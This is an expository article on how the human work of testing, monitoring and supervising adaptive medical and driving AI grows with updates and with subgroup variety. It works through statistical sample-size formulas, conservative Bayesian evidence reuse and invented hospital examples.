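# How the Work of Overseeing Adaptive AI Grows with Novelty and Variety in High-Stakes Uses

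## What it takes to oversee a system that keeps changing

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Hospitals use learned systems to find bleeding on head scans, and carmakers use them to steer cars. The maker tests the system before selling it, but the system and its surroundings keep changing afterwards, for example when the maker retrains the model, a hospital buys a different scanner or the patient population ages. After each change, someone has to work out how much the earlier evidence of safety still counts. The human work needed to keep the system acceptably safe is its *oversight burden*. People measure it in labelled cases, test miles, reviewer hours, reports or money.

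The rules for medical devices were developed for products that don't change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This approach suits a hip implant better than software. By June 2026 the agency had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, the majority in radiology, cardiology and neurology. How often their makers and users have to ask whether old evidence still applies depends a good deal on how the systems change.

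### Locked, updated and continuously learning systems

A *locked model* gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, until its maker releases a new version. This definition follows the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The FDA's examples range from a simple look-up table to a complex classifier. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, reached the US market in 2018 as a locked model.

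An *adaptive system* is a learned system whose behaviour changes after release. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, distinguish two ways this happens. With periodic updates, the maker retrains or recalibrates the model in a batch and releases the result under controlled conditions. With continuous learning, the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training sets) shift in near real time. Tesla, for example, updates its driver-assistance software periodically, training new versions on its own computers and sending them to customers' cars over the air. A simpler system, the junk-mail filter in the Thunderbird mail program, is a clear example of continuous learning. It revises its statistics when the user marks a message as junk, so two copies of the program can end up sorting the same message differently.

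The FDA paper splits adaptation into learning, when the algorithm takes in new cases, and updating, when the new version goes into use. If a maker updates in steps, people can run tests between those two stages, and the product is in effect a series of locked models, each with its own test results. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* recommends this approach for monitoring devices that contain AI, with the model learning in a low-risk setting and then staying frozen until the next planned iteration. Continuous learning leaves almost no time between the stages. A new version may appear with each case, so nobody can fully test every version, and the evidence has to concern the learning procedure and any limits the maker has put on it.

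Most AI systems used in medicine are effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer. Some locked models do receive updates. Regulation is a large part of why models are locked. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) reports that many makers turn off a system's learning when it goes into use to avoid needing a new FDA approval. China's regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* finds that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. European device law has no explicit provision for algorithms that teach themselves after release, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests that this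 gap may lead makers to freeze their models.

There are partial exceptions. ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays, received the European CE mark in 2022 as the first fully autonomous medical AI, and Raz and colleagues write that the certificate covered retraining after deployment. But the program may issue reports on its own only for healthy patients. In the United States, a maker can obtain approval for specified future updates through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. This count probably understates how many devices change, because a maker without a plan can still update its device, with a new submission if the change requires one.

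Companies usually update driving software in steps. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, installs new software releases across its fleet, much as Tesla does with its customers' cars. The vehicles collect data on the road, and the companies train the software elsewhere.

### Testing, monitoring and live supervision

The maker does most of the testing before a release or an update. Its staff run the new version on cases that were not in the model's training data and compare the outputs with the correct answers. They measure this work in labelled cases in medicine and partly in test miles in driving. The buyer may also test the model, because one that did well on the maker's data can do worse on data from the buyer's scanners. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) includes a protocol for such a site acceptance test among its templates for hospitals. Where the law requires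 a submission, the regulator's reviewers then spend hours on it.

Monitoring and reporting begin once the product is in use. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms describes monitoring as regularly collecting and analysing data on a deployed system to catch falling performance, misuse and safety problems. No single party can do all of this. In Lee and colleagues' account, developers keep the update records and monitoring plans, hospitals capture the data and report incidents, and regulators set the criteria for when a bad signal must lead to action. The natural units for measuring this work are reports filed, labelled cases reviewed and hours of analysts' time.

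Live supervision means that a person follows the system's outputs as they arrive and can override or stop it before harm occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. The paper distinguishes this from the slower work of a designer who looks for trouble across many cases and eventually retrains the model ("systemic" oversight), and of a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. Both of those belong under monitoring. Live supervision is measured in hours, or sometimes in the number of outputs a person checks.

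The person supervising a self-driving car in real time may be a driver with hands near the wheel or someone in a distant control room. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the proceedings of a 2025 workshop (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), sketches the second arrangement as an illustration. One person is responsible for a fleet within a defined area but does not watch it continuously. The cars pass critical situations to that person, who can change a route, send help or put a vehicle into a safe state, while the car makes any decision that cannot wait. The hours of supervision then depend on the number of cars and how often they call, and several calls can arrive at once.

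These jobs grow for different reasons, which affects how the work should be counted. Testing recurs with each change, monitoring lasts as long as the product is in use, and live supervision rises with the volume of use. A hospital that doubles its scans may need more live supervision even if the model never changes. One person can also do two of the jobs at once. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who overrides a wrong output and also reports the pattern to the people responsible for the system as a whole. A careless count would include that time twice. Their definition of human oversight covers monitoring and intervention during use, so an account of all the work must also include testing before release, which is the first work an update creates.

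### Novelty and variety

*Novelty* is how far the present version or setting differs from those covered by the safety evidence. The FDA's 2019 paper gives examples of both kinds. The version is new when a maker retrains a program that looks for breast lesions on mammograms, using new images from the same kind of patient, and the program becomes more sensitive. The setting is new when a maker extends a CT program to scanners from additional manufacturers, or extends a product for adults to children. A new setting can require new evidence even if the model has hardly changed. A hospital can also create a new setting on its own, by using a locked model on patients unlike those in the original study.

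The two often occur together. The FDA paper notes that its categories overlap, and one of its examples is a detector of irregular heartbeat that adds blood-oxygen data as an input. This requires a changed model and also depends on a sensor that the earlier evidence did not cover. Novelty is also a matter of degree. Recalibrating a risk score is a smaller step than replacing the model's architecture, but the size of a code change does not reliably predict how much the system's behaviour will change.

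*Variety* is the number and rarity of the different users, inputs and settings that a system must serve. Some of it comes from the users. Patients differ in age, sex, illness and ancestry, and a good average can hide a bad result in a small *subgroup*, a part of the user population for which testers measure performance separately. Variety also comes from equipment and surroundings. These are part of a system's *operating conditions*, which are the users, inputs and surroundings for which its maker intends it. Ardic and Dinc note that in heart medicine, CT programs face different makes of scanner and image reconstruction methods, programs that read electrocardiograms face different devices, sampling rates and filters, and programs that read ultrasound depend on the skill of whoever holds the probe. A driving system has to cope with night, rain, roadworks and the habits of other drivers.

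A new patient group adds both novelty and variety, but only the variety lasts. When a hospital first extends an alert to its children's ward, the ward is novel. Once the hospital has gathered enough evidence there, the ward is no longer novel, but it still adds variety because the hospital may have to check the next update there too.

### Drift and labels

A hospital can keep changing after its model is locked. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, while the model stays the same. If doctors start ordering a certain blood test for every patient instead of only for those who look ill, the inputs have drifted. The relation drifts when, for example, a new treatment saves many patients who would once have got worse, because the same readings now go with a lower risk, even if the inputs look the same as before. The FDA glossary uses "data drift"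 only for changes in the inputs, which are easier to see because a computer can compare this month's inputs with last year's without knowing the outcomes.

Ardic and Dinc note that even a locked model can perform differently as populations and uses evolve. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that documented calibration drift in models that estimate the risk of acute kidney injury. Calibration is the match between predicted and observed frequencies, so that among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the event. Locking a model avoids the novelty of new versions but not that of changing surroundings, so the maker may still have to update the model just to maintain its performance.

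To find out whether performance has slipped, people need *labels*, which are the correct answers for individual cases, obtained from an expert, a test or a later outcome. Hospitals already record some of these, such as deaths and transfers to intensive care, so collecting them takes little extra work. Others take a specialist's time. For example, a radiologist has to read a scan again without seeing the model's answer, and one reading is not enough if radiologists disagree about such scans. Some answers can be confirmed only by a biopsy, which doctors will not perform on a healthy-looking patient just to check the model.

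Labels based on outcomes also arrive late. If a program forecasts illness within five years, its predictions cannot be fully scored until those five years have passed, and by then its maker may have replaced it several times. Rare events add to the delay, because a reviewer may go through many uneventful cases or miles of driving before reaching one that tests the system where it matters. A useful alert can also make its own label misleading. If a nurse responds and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert with no event after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

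### A ledger, and an invented hospital

A simple ledger keeps these quantities in view:

**testing work = number of changes × number of separately tested groups × cases per group × cost per case**

The cost of supervision, which is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly cost of the supervisor's time, is added to the cost of testing. Novelty increases the number of changes to test, and perhaps also the number of cases per group, if a larger change needs a larger test. Variety increases the number of groups. Labels account for much of the cost per case. When monitoring relies on labelled cases, each scheduled check counts as another round of testing. The hours that staff spend on incident reports count as supervision.

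The ledger is a bookkeeping aid, not a law. Multiplying its factors assumes that every change requires testing every group from the start, which may not be true. The work could be less than the product suggests, because one patient can belong to several groups and count in the test of each, and evidence from the last version may carry over in part to the next. It could also be more, because rare patients may be harder to find than common ones, and a series of updates can add up to a decline even if each passes a test against an earlier version, a problem known as bio-creep. Determining whether the factors really multiply requires evidence from statistical theory, simulations and the records of deployed systems.

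In this invented example, a hospital runs an alert that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate suddenly, such as by going into cardiac arrest. The hospital has 10,000 admissions a month, and the patient deteriorates in 5% of them. The smallest patient group for which the hospital wants separate results makes up 2% of admissions. The alert's maker updates it every three months and tests each new version. A small team at the hospital monitors the alert and reports problems, and the nurses supervise it live by deciding at the bedside whether a warning needs a response. Real hospitals would have different figures.

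## Statistical theory: how much new testing a change requires

The ledger multiplies the number of changes by the number of cases needed to test each one, and statistical theory bears on both numbers. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to support a safety claim about a system that stays the same. Engineers and statisticians disagree about how much of that testing must be repeated when the system changes.

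### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose that a system fails on every trial with the same unknown probability, and that no trial affects another. A trial might be a patient, a mile of driving or a demand on a safety system. If the failure probability is p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a system failing at rate p would get through with a probability of only 1−C. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 1−C gives the number of failure-free trials:

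**n = ln(1−C) / ln(1−p)**

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about −3, and for a small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The 95% confidence means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe.

In the invented hospital, 500 patients deteriorate each month. To claim that the alert misses fewer than 1 in 100 of them, the hospital needs the alert to catch 299 deteriorating patients in a row, which takes less than three weeks. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 patients in a row, which takes about six months, but the maker replaces the alert every three months. These are minimum figures, because a real alert would miss some patients. A single miss raises the number of patients needed from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the claimed limit on the miss rate.

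### Miles and deaths

The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its limit. The formula then requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the same test takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

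Even a good fleet is unlikely to achieve a perfect record over such a distance. If its true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would still have 2.4 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none would be about 9%. To show an improvement, testers have to count the deaths that occur and tell the fleet's rate apart from the human one. With h for the human rate and r for the fleet's true rate, the distance required is

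**n = r × (2.49 / (h − r))²**

The constant 2.49 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Detecting a 20% improvement takes more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance the fleet would have about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, a difference just large enough to rule out luck. Testers who accept a 50% chance of missing the improvement can stop at 5 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance, and detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

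An update raises the same kind of question, since its maker often expects only a modest improvement over the last version. The comparison is harder in one respect, because the old version's death rate is an estimate from limited driving, whereas Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known. They note that an uncertain benchmark requires still more miles. They also point to a less demanding option, a non-inferiority test, in which testers try to show only that the new system is not worse by more than a small margin.

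### The limits of testing alone

Software engineers met this obstacle well before driverless cars reached public roads. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the reliability some systems need. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this argument to driverless cars. They suggest one death in 10 billion miles as a likely safety target, for which 3/p is 30 billion miles without a death.

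A long record without failures also supports weaker predictions than one might expect. Suppose an assessor initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next n trials also pass without one is (n+1)/(2n+1), or about one half. If each mile counts as a trial, then after a million miles without a failure, this assessor would put the chance of another million without one at about one half. The product may go on to drive billions of miles.

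Other kinds of evidence have to make up the difference. Engineers can verify the design of conventional software, but Zhao and colleagues note that this is not yet possible for the learned parts of a car. They are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods.

### Discard the old evidence or keep it

All of these counts assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. If an update voids the earlier evidence, n starts again at zero. The hypothetical hospital would then never finish its six-month test, and the maker of the 100 cars would have to freeze its software for 12.5 years. Repairs can also restart the count. A fatal crash during testing would call for a redesign, which could make the data on deaths obsolete (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous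 Vehicles from Road Testing*).

Some engineers would accept the restart. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, hold that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software the claim is about. They concede that frequent updates may then make the necessary testing impossible. But they think reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component is "likely to be infeasible", because people cannot explain how the models work. They don't consider a record of steady improvement enough either, since the next version may break the trend.

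The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, is similarly strict. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this excessive because small changes rarely ruin a reliable system, though they can. In their view, the old record remains relevant, and the difficulty is working out how much less it should count.

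At the other extreme, an assessor keeps the old system's whole record once somebody has argued that the new system is no worse. US medical device law requires "substantial equivalence", and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) observes that such rules don't specify how much weight the belief that the new system is no worse should have alongside new tests, so assessors often reuse all of the old evidence or none of it.

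Full reuse is dangerous if the belief that the new environment is no harder than the old one is wrong. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, the unit that tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5, which broke up less than a minute after its first launch in 1996. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the platform as a famous case of this mistaken belief.

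### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to give old evidence partial weight. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability distribution, called the prior, to the possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution directly gives the probability that the system is safe enough. But the assessor has to specify the whole prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on parts of the prior for which nobody had good reason to choose one shape over another.

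The conservative method requires only a few beliefs, and it proceeds in five steps:

1. The assessor chooses a claim, for example that the failure rate is below p.
2. The assessor writes down how probable the test results would be at each possible failure rate.
3. The assessor states the few prior beliefs that other evidence can support, for example 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal.
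4. The analysis considers every prior consistent with those beliefs. There are infinitely many, so it relies on a theorem to find the worst.
5. The assessor reports the confidence that this worst prior gives after the tests.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Before any road testing, their assessor is 90% sure that the car meets a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst prior puts that 90% exactly at the design goal, the highest death rate that still meets it, and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car at that rate makes the claim false, but it is more likely to complete the test without a death than a far more dangerous car.

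The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence. The clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance in the RAND report. If the assessor is only 10% sure that the car meets the design goal, the odds start at 1 to 9. The clean miles then have to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

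The saving also depends on there being no deaths in the record. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 79 billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation that treated all death rates as equally likely beforehand required 6.4 billion. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the death rate is below the design goal, because the assessor stated no belief in any lower rate.

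### Carrying evidence over to a new version

After a change, the assessor has two unknown failure rates, the old and the new, and must also state how probable it is that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for a new software version and for a move to a new city. In their example, the old version has already driven 69 million miles without a death. The table gives the driving required for 95% confidence that deaths per mile are no higher than with human drivers.

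| Situation and belief | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| One version, no stated belief (the RAND method) | 275 million |
| One version, 90% sure of the design goal | 69 million |
| One version, 10% sure of the design goal | 476 million |
| New version, certain that it is no worse | 0 |
| New version, 99% sure that it is no worse | about 19 million |
| New version, 80% sure that it is no worse | about 170 million |

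In the last row, the new version needs more than twice as much driving as the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably no worse. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting the old version, namely a 90% belief that it met its design goal, but has only an indirect argument for the new one.

As the old version's clean record grows, the amount of new driving required falls at first and then rises without limit. It rises because, in the worst case that a 20% doubt allows, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. An almost perfect car would produce a clean record, so each additional clean mile by the old version makes this case more credible relative to the others.

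In this example, increasing confidence from 80% to 99% saves about 150 million miles of road testing. To justify that confidence, engineers have to analyse the update, check its design and look up how often similar updates went wrong, which is also oversight work. The method can shift work from road testing to analysis, and whether the total falls depends on how hard the analysis is.

### A better successor and a misleading shortcut

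Littlewood and colleagues study the replacement of one safety system by another, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They measure reliability as the probability of failure on a demand. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 0.11, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that it fails every time. Tests quickly rule this out, so ten demands without a failure reduce the figure to about 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.00104. It never falls below 0.001, because the assessor stated no belief that the old system might be better than that.

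An assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might use everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic once the new system starts passing tests, even though it seems cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail on 1 in 10 demands or on 1 in 10,000. The new system is the same in the good case but fails on only 1 in 1,000 demands in the bad case, so it is certain to be no worse. It then passes 100 tests. Under the shortcut, the assessor reasons that a system failing on 1 in 10 demands would almost never pass 100 tests, concludes that this must be the good case, and expects a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the improvement has made the bad case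 harder to detect. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands passes 100 tests about 90% of the time, so the bad case remains almost as likely as the good one. The correct failure probability is about 5 in 10,000, five times the assessor's estimate.

The effect grows with testing. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is certain of the improvement, and 100,000 demands without a failure reduce the worst-case expected failure probability to 2.6 in 100,000. The shortcut gives about 0.9 in 100,000 for the same example.

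Believing that a change is an improvement doesn't always reduce the testing needed either. In that example, the conservative method needs far fewer tests than the ordinary failure-free test at 99% confidence, which would take about 175,000 demands to support the same figure. In a similar example with only 90% confidence in the improvement, 100,000 demands under the conservative method support a weaker figure, which the ordinary test would reach with about 40,000. These comparisons are rough because the two methods define confidence differently.

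The conservative method depends on someone being able to justify the probability that the changed system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had estimated this probability in practice. They suggest that engineers could draw on the track record of similar repairs, formal analysis of both programs or the design of the change. A carmaker that adds an independent emergency brake to unchanged software has a fairly strong argument. Retraining is much harder to argue about because it can alter behaviour in situations nobody considered. The objection from Bloomfield and colleagues applies most strongly here, since they doubt whether anyone can defend a high probability that a retrained model is no worse. Without that probability, an assessor gets little benefit from the miles driven before the change, even under the conservative method.

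### Claims of improvement that sound alike

The grounds for believing that a new system is no worse than the old one matter as well as the strength of that belief. Salako and colleagues compare several arguments for it. One is that the new system's makers used a better development process. Better processes usually produce better systems, but the old system may have turned out unusually well, in which case the new one could easily be worse. Another is that engineers added an independent safety monitor to the old system. The new system should then fail only where the old one would also have failed, however good the old one was.

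Both arguments might lead an assessor to say "I am 95% sure that it is no worse". But they put different constraints on the prior, so the same test results can support different levels of confidence. Salako and colleagues warn assessors to base their choice of constraint on the evidence, not on which one gives the most favourable answer.

They also find that a modest increase in an assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one may not reduce the required testing. This can happen when the assessor is more confident that both versions meet the design goal. Additional evidence from the old version also eventually stops helping. In an example with a limit of one failure in 100 million runs, confidence in the new version peaked when the old one had completed between 460 and 530 million clean runs, depending on the assessor's beliefs. Further clean runs of the old version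 lowered that confidence under every form of belief they examined.

### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published a worked example in August 2026. A driverless car has operated in a city in autumn and winter, and its owner wants to claim that it will fail in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in spring and summer. The car and its software stay the same, but difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of the total instead of 14%, so the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car meets a stricter limit of at most 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios.

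With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season and none from the old, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises this only to about 0.899. The paper estimates that those 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones, or roughly one new scenario for every eight old ones. The benefit of adding old scenarios also levels off, and its maximum depends on the stated beliefs.

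The figures are best treated as an illustration. The paper is short and omits the proof of its theorem, citing earlier work for similar proofs. The drop from 14% to 9% makes the 90% a reasonable judgement, but no formula connects the two. The exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 would change with the assessor's beliefs. It also does not apply directly to software updates, which the paper leaves to future work. No record can show that a retrained model is no worse than its predecessor as simply as weather records can show that summer has less rain than winter.

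### What the old record has to contain

Evidence can be carried over only if someone recorded it in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that show when a system failed but not how. Their example is a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. A log of "four failures in 50,000 decisions" could mean that the monitor braked needlessly four times or that it missed four real hazards. They find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

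For better records, engineers have to store the software version, driving conditions and sensor data for each decision, and reviewers have to work out what the right decision would have been. If the monitor let the car continue, reviewers can often tell from what happened next. But if it braked, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as they do for a hospital alert that a nurse acted on in time.

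## Statistical theory: how testing grows with the variety of users and conditions

The counts in the previous section do not distinguish between kinds of patients or kinds of miles. Getting a separate answer for each group takes more testing, and how much more depends largely on the size of the smallest group.

### The rarest group sets the size of the test

Suppose that the invented hospital wants to estimate its alert's *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert gives a warning. If the true figure is about 80%, an estimate within a margin d, at 95% confidence, takes this many deteriorating patients:

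**n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / d²**

For a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 246 admissions that deteriorate (n = 246). Only 5% of admissions deteriorate, so it has to follow about 4,920 admissions, which takes two weeks. To get the same margin for the group that makes up 2% of admissions, it needs about 246,000 admissions in total, which takes 25 months. By then the maker will have replaced the alert eight times.

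| Margin | Deteriorating patients | Admissions, all patients | Admissions, for the 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 1,240 (4 days) | 62,000 (6 months) |
| 5 points | 246 | 4,920 (2 weeks) | 246,000 (25 months) |
| 2.5 points | 984 | 19,680 (2 months) | 984,000 (8 years) |

These figures hold only if patients in the small group deteriorate as often as everyone else. If they deteriorate half as often, the wait doubles. The hospital must also identify every deterioration, including those the alert missed. If staff noticed deterioration only in patients the alert had flagged, the alert's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

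Researchers choose how wide a margin to accept. Those planning a trial of a blood test for stroke, described in *Evaluation of the prehospital diagnostic accuracy of a novel point-of-care test*, accepted 8.26 points with 800 patients. But even with a margin of 10 points, the hospital would need six months for its small group, twice as long as each version lasts.

Most of the extra burden is waiting for enough cases. Of the 246,000 admissions, only 4,920 belong to the small group, and if the records identify them, staff need to check only those. Nine hospitals of the same size could gather the cases within three months by sharing data, if the alert performs alike in all of them. Testers who work from an archive can avoid the wait by setting a quota for each group. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* planned for 1,000 radiographs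 of each body part, 15,000 in all, with fractures in about 15%. With quotas, the work grows with the number of groups, as in the ledger. When testers take patients as they arrive, the rarest group determines the wait, and adding a more common group doesn't lengthen it.

Published tests of medical AI are often too small to measure performance separately for each group of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in a sex, age or ethnic group and the product's results for that group. As an illustration, the review also calculates how many patients are needed to compare men and women when testing programs that detect tuberculosis. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points requires 139 infected people of each sex,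 or 1,399 patients per sex if 10% have the disease. By this standard, 14 of 21 datasets were probably too small. Most other comparisons would need more patients in total, because men and women are about the largest groups anyone could choose.

Even a large study can have subgroups too small for precise estimates. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, yet 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Among 35 cases from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than without it, but the confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, had 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In *One Size Fits None* (2025), the confidence intervals for a model that predicts deaths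 were very wide in many of the smaller subgroups.

Small groups have the most room for hidden failure. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group can have behind a given average:

**lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share**

With an overall sensitivity of 84%, sensitivity in a group that makes up 47% of patients could be as low as 66%. In the invented hospital, the alert could catch 98% of all deteriorating patients and still miss every one in the 2% group. These are worst cases, but the average alone cannot rule them out.

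### Making many claims at once

Testers who make claims about many groups have more chances to be wrong. In the failure-free test, a group whose miss rate is right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 20 groups were all at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5%, testers can divide that allowance equally among the K groups, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each group then needs this many cases without a failure:

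**n = ln(K / 0.05) / p**

For 20 groups and a limit of 1 miss in 100, each group needs about 600 cases instead of 299. The total is about 12,000, or 40 times the 299 needed for a single group. The correction only doubles the number of cases per group, because the logarithm grows slowly, and testing 20 groups multiplies that number by 20.

The hospital can avoid the doubling if it needs only one verdict and will use the alert only if all 20 groups pass. An alert that is unsafe for one group would then have to pass that group's test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, so 299 cases per group are enough. But a good alert would rarely pass all 20 tests either. If it missed only 1 patient in 1,000 in every group, it would pass any one test 74% of the time but all 20 only about once in 400 attempts. A practical test would have to allow a few misses, which takes more cases.

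Medical studies handle this differently. The fracture study treated each body part as a separate study and made no correction. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared each subgroup with all other patients and applied the Bonferroni correction. In such comparisons, the correction makes false reports of a disparity less likely, but it also makes a real disparity harder to establish. A reader who sees "no significant difference" therefore needs to know the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patients on whom clinical models disagree, recommends reporting both the power and the correction. Its own data provided adequate power for the broad group of cardiac patients, but estimates for smaller groups defined by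 combinations of characteristics were less certain.

### Borrowing evidence from other groups

So far, each group has started without any evidence. But if the hospital knows that the alert works for most patients, it knows something about the remaining 2% too. *Partial pooling* uses this knowledge by moving each group's result towards the overall result, and it moves small groups the furthest. A simple version adds m imaginary patients to the group, for whom the alert does as well as it does overall:

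**estimate = (n × group's sensitivity + m × overall sensitivity) / (n + m)**

Here n is the number of deteriorating patients in the group, and m = S(1−S)/τ², where S is the overall sensitivity and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true sensitivities.

In three months, about 30 patients in the 2% group deteriorate. Suppose the alert warns of 18 of them, or 60%, compared with 80% for the whole hospital. If τ is 5 points, m is 64 and the pooled estimate is about 74%. Pooling reduces the margin of error from about 14 points, using the 30 patients alone, to 8. To reach a margin of 5 points, the hospital would need 182 deteriorating patients from the group instead of 246, which would take 18 months instead of 25.

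Pooling can also hide the failure that testers are looking for. If the alert catches only 60% of cases in this group, the estimate of 74% hides most of the shortfall. The result also depends heavily on the choice of τ. With τ at 2.5 points, m is 256, and the group would meet the 5-point target before any of its patients had deteriorated. That precision would come entirely from the assumption that groups differ little. Testers can estimate τ from groups with plenty of data, but this works poorly when the model fails a group for a reason specific to that group. Children, for example, have higher normal heart rates than adults, so agreement among adult wards is weak evidence about the children's ward.

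*SureMap* (2024) describes the extreme case of pooling, in which testers give every group the overall average. This estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it is generally biased unless all groups perform alike. Regression pools more selectively. It might estimate results for older women with diabetes from results for older people, women and people with diabetes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its version can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such a method still has trouble if the failure arises only in the combination and there are too few cases to show it. The same paper says testers tend to leave very small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", which may be worse than using regression.

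Another way to save work is to have a program search existing results for groups with many errors, then have staff test only those groups thoroughly by collecting new labels. The new labels are necessary because the worst of many results is partly bad luck. If the alert's true sensitivity were 80% in every group, the chance of catching 18 or fewer of 30 deteriorating patients would be about 1% in a group chosen beforehand. Across 50 such groups, the chance of at least one result that bad would be 38%. A search also cannot show that the alert works well for a group that barely appears in the data, so staff still need to deliberately collect data on the rarest patients.

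### Combinations of conditions

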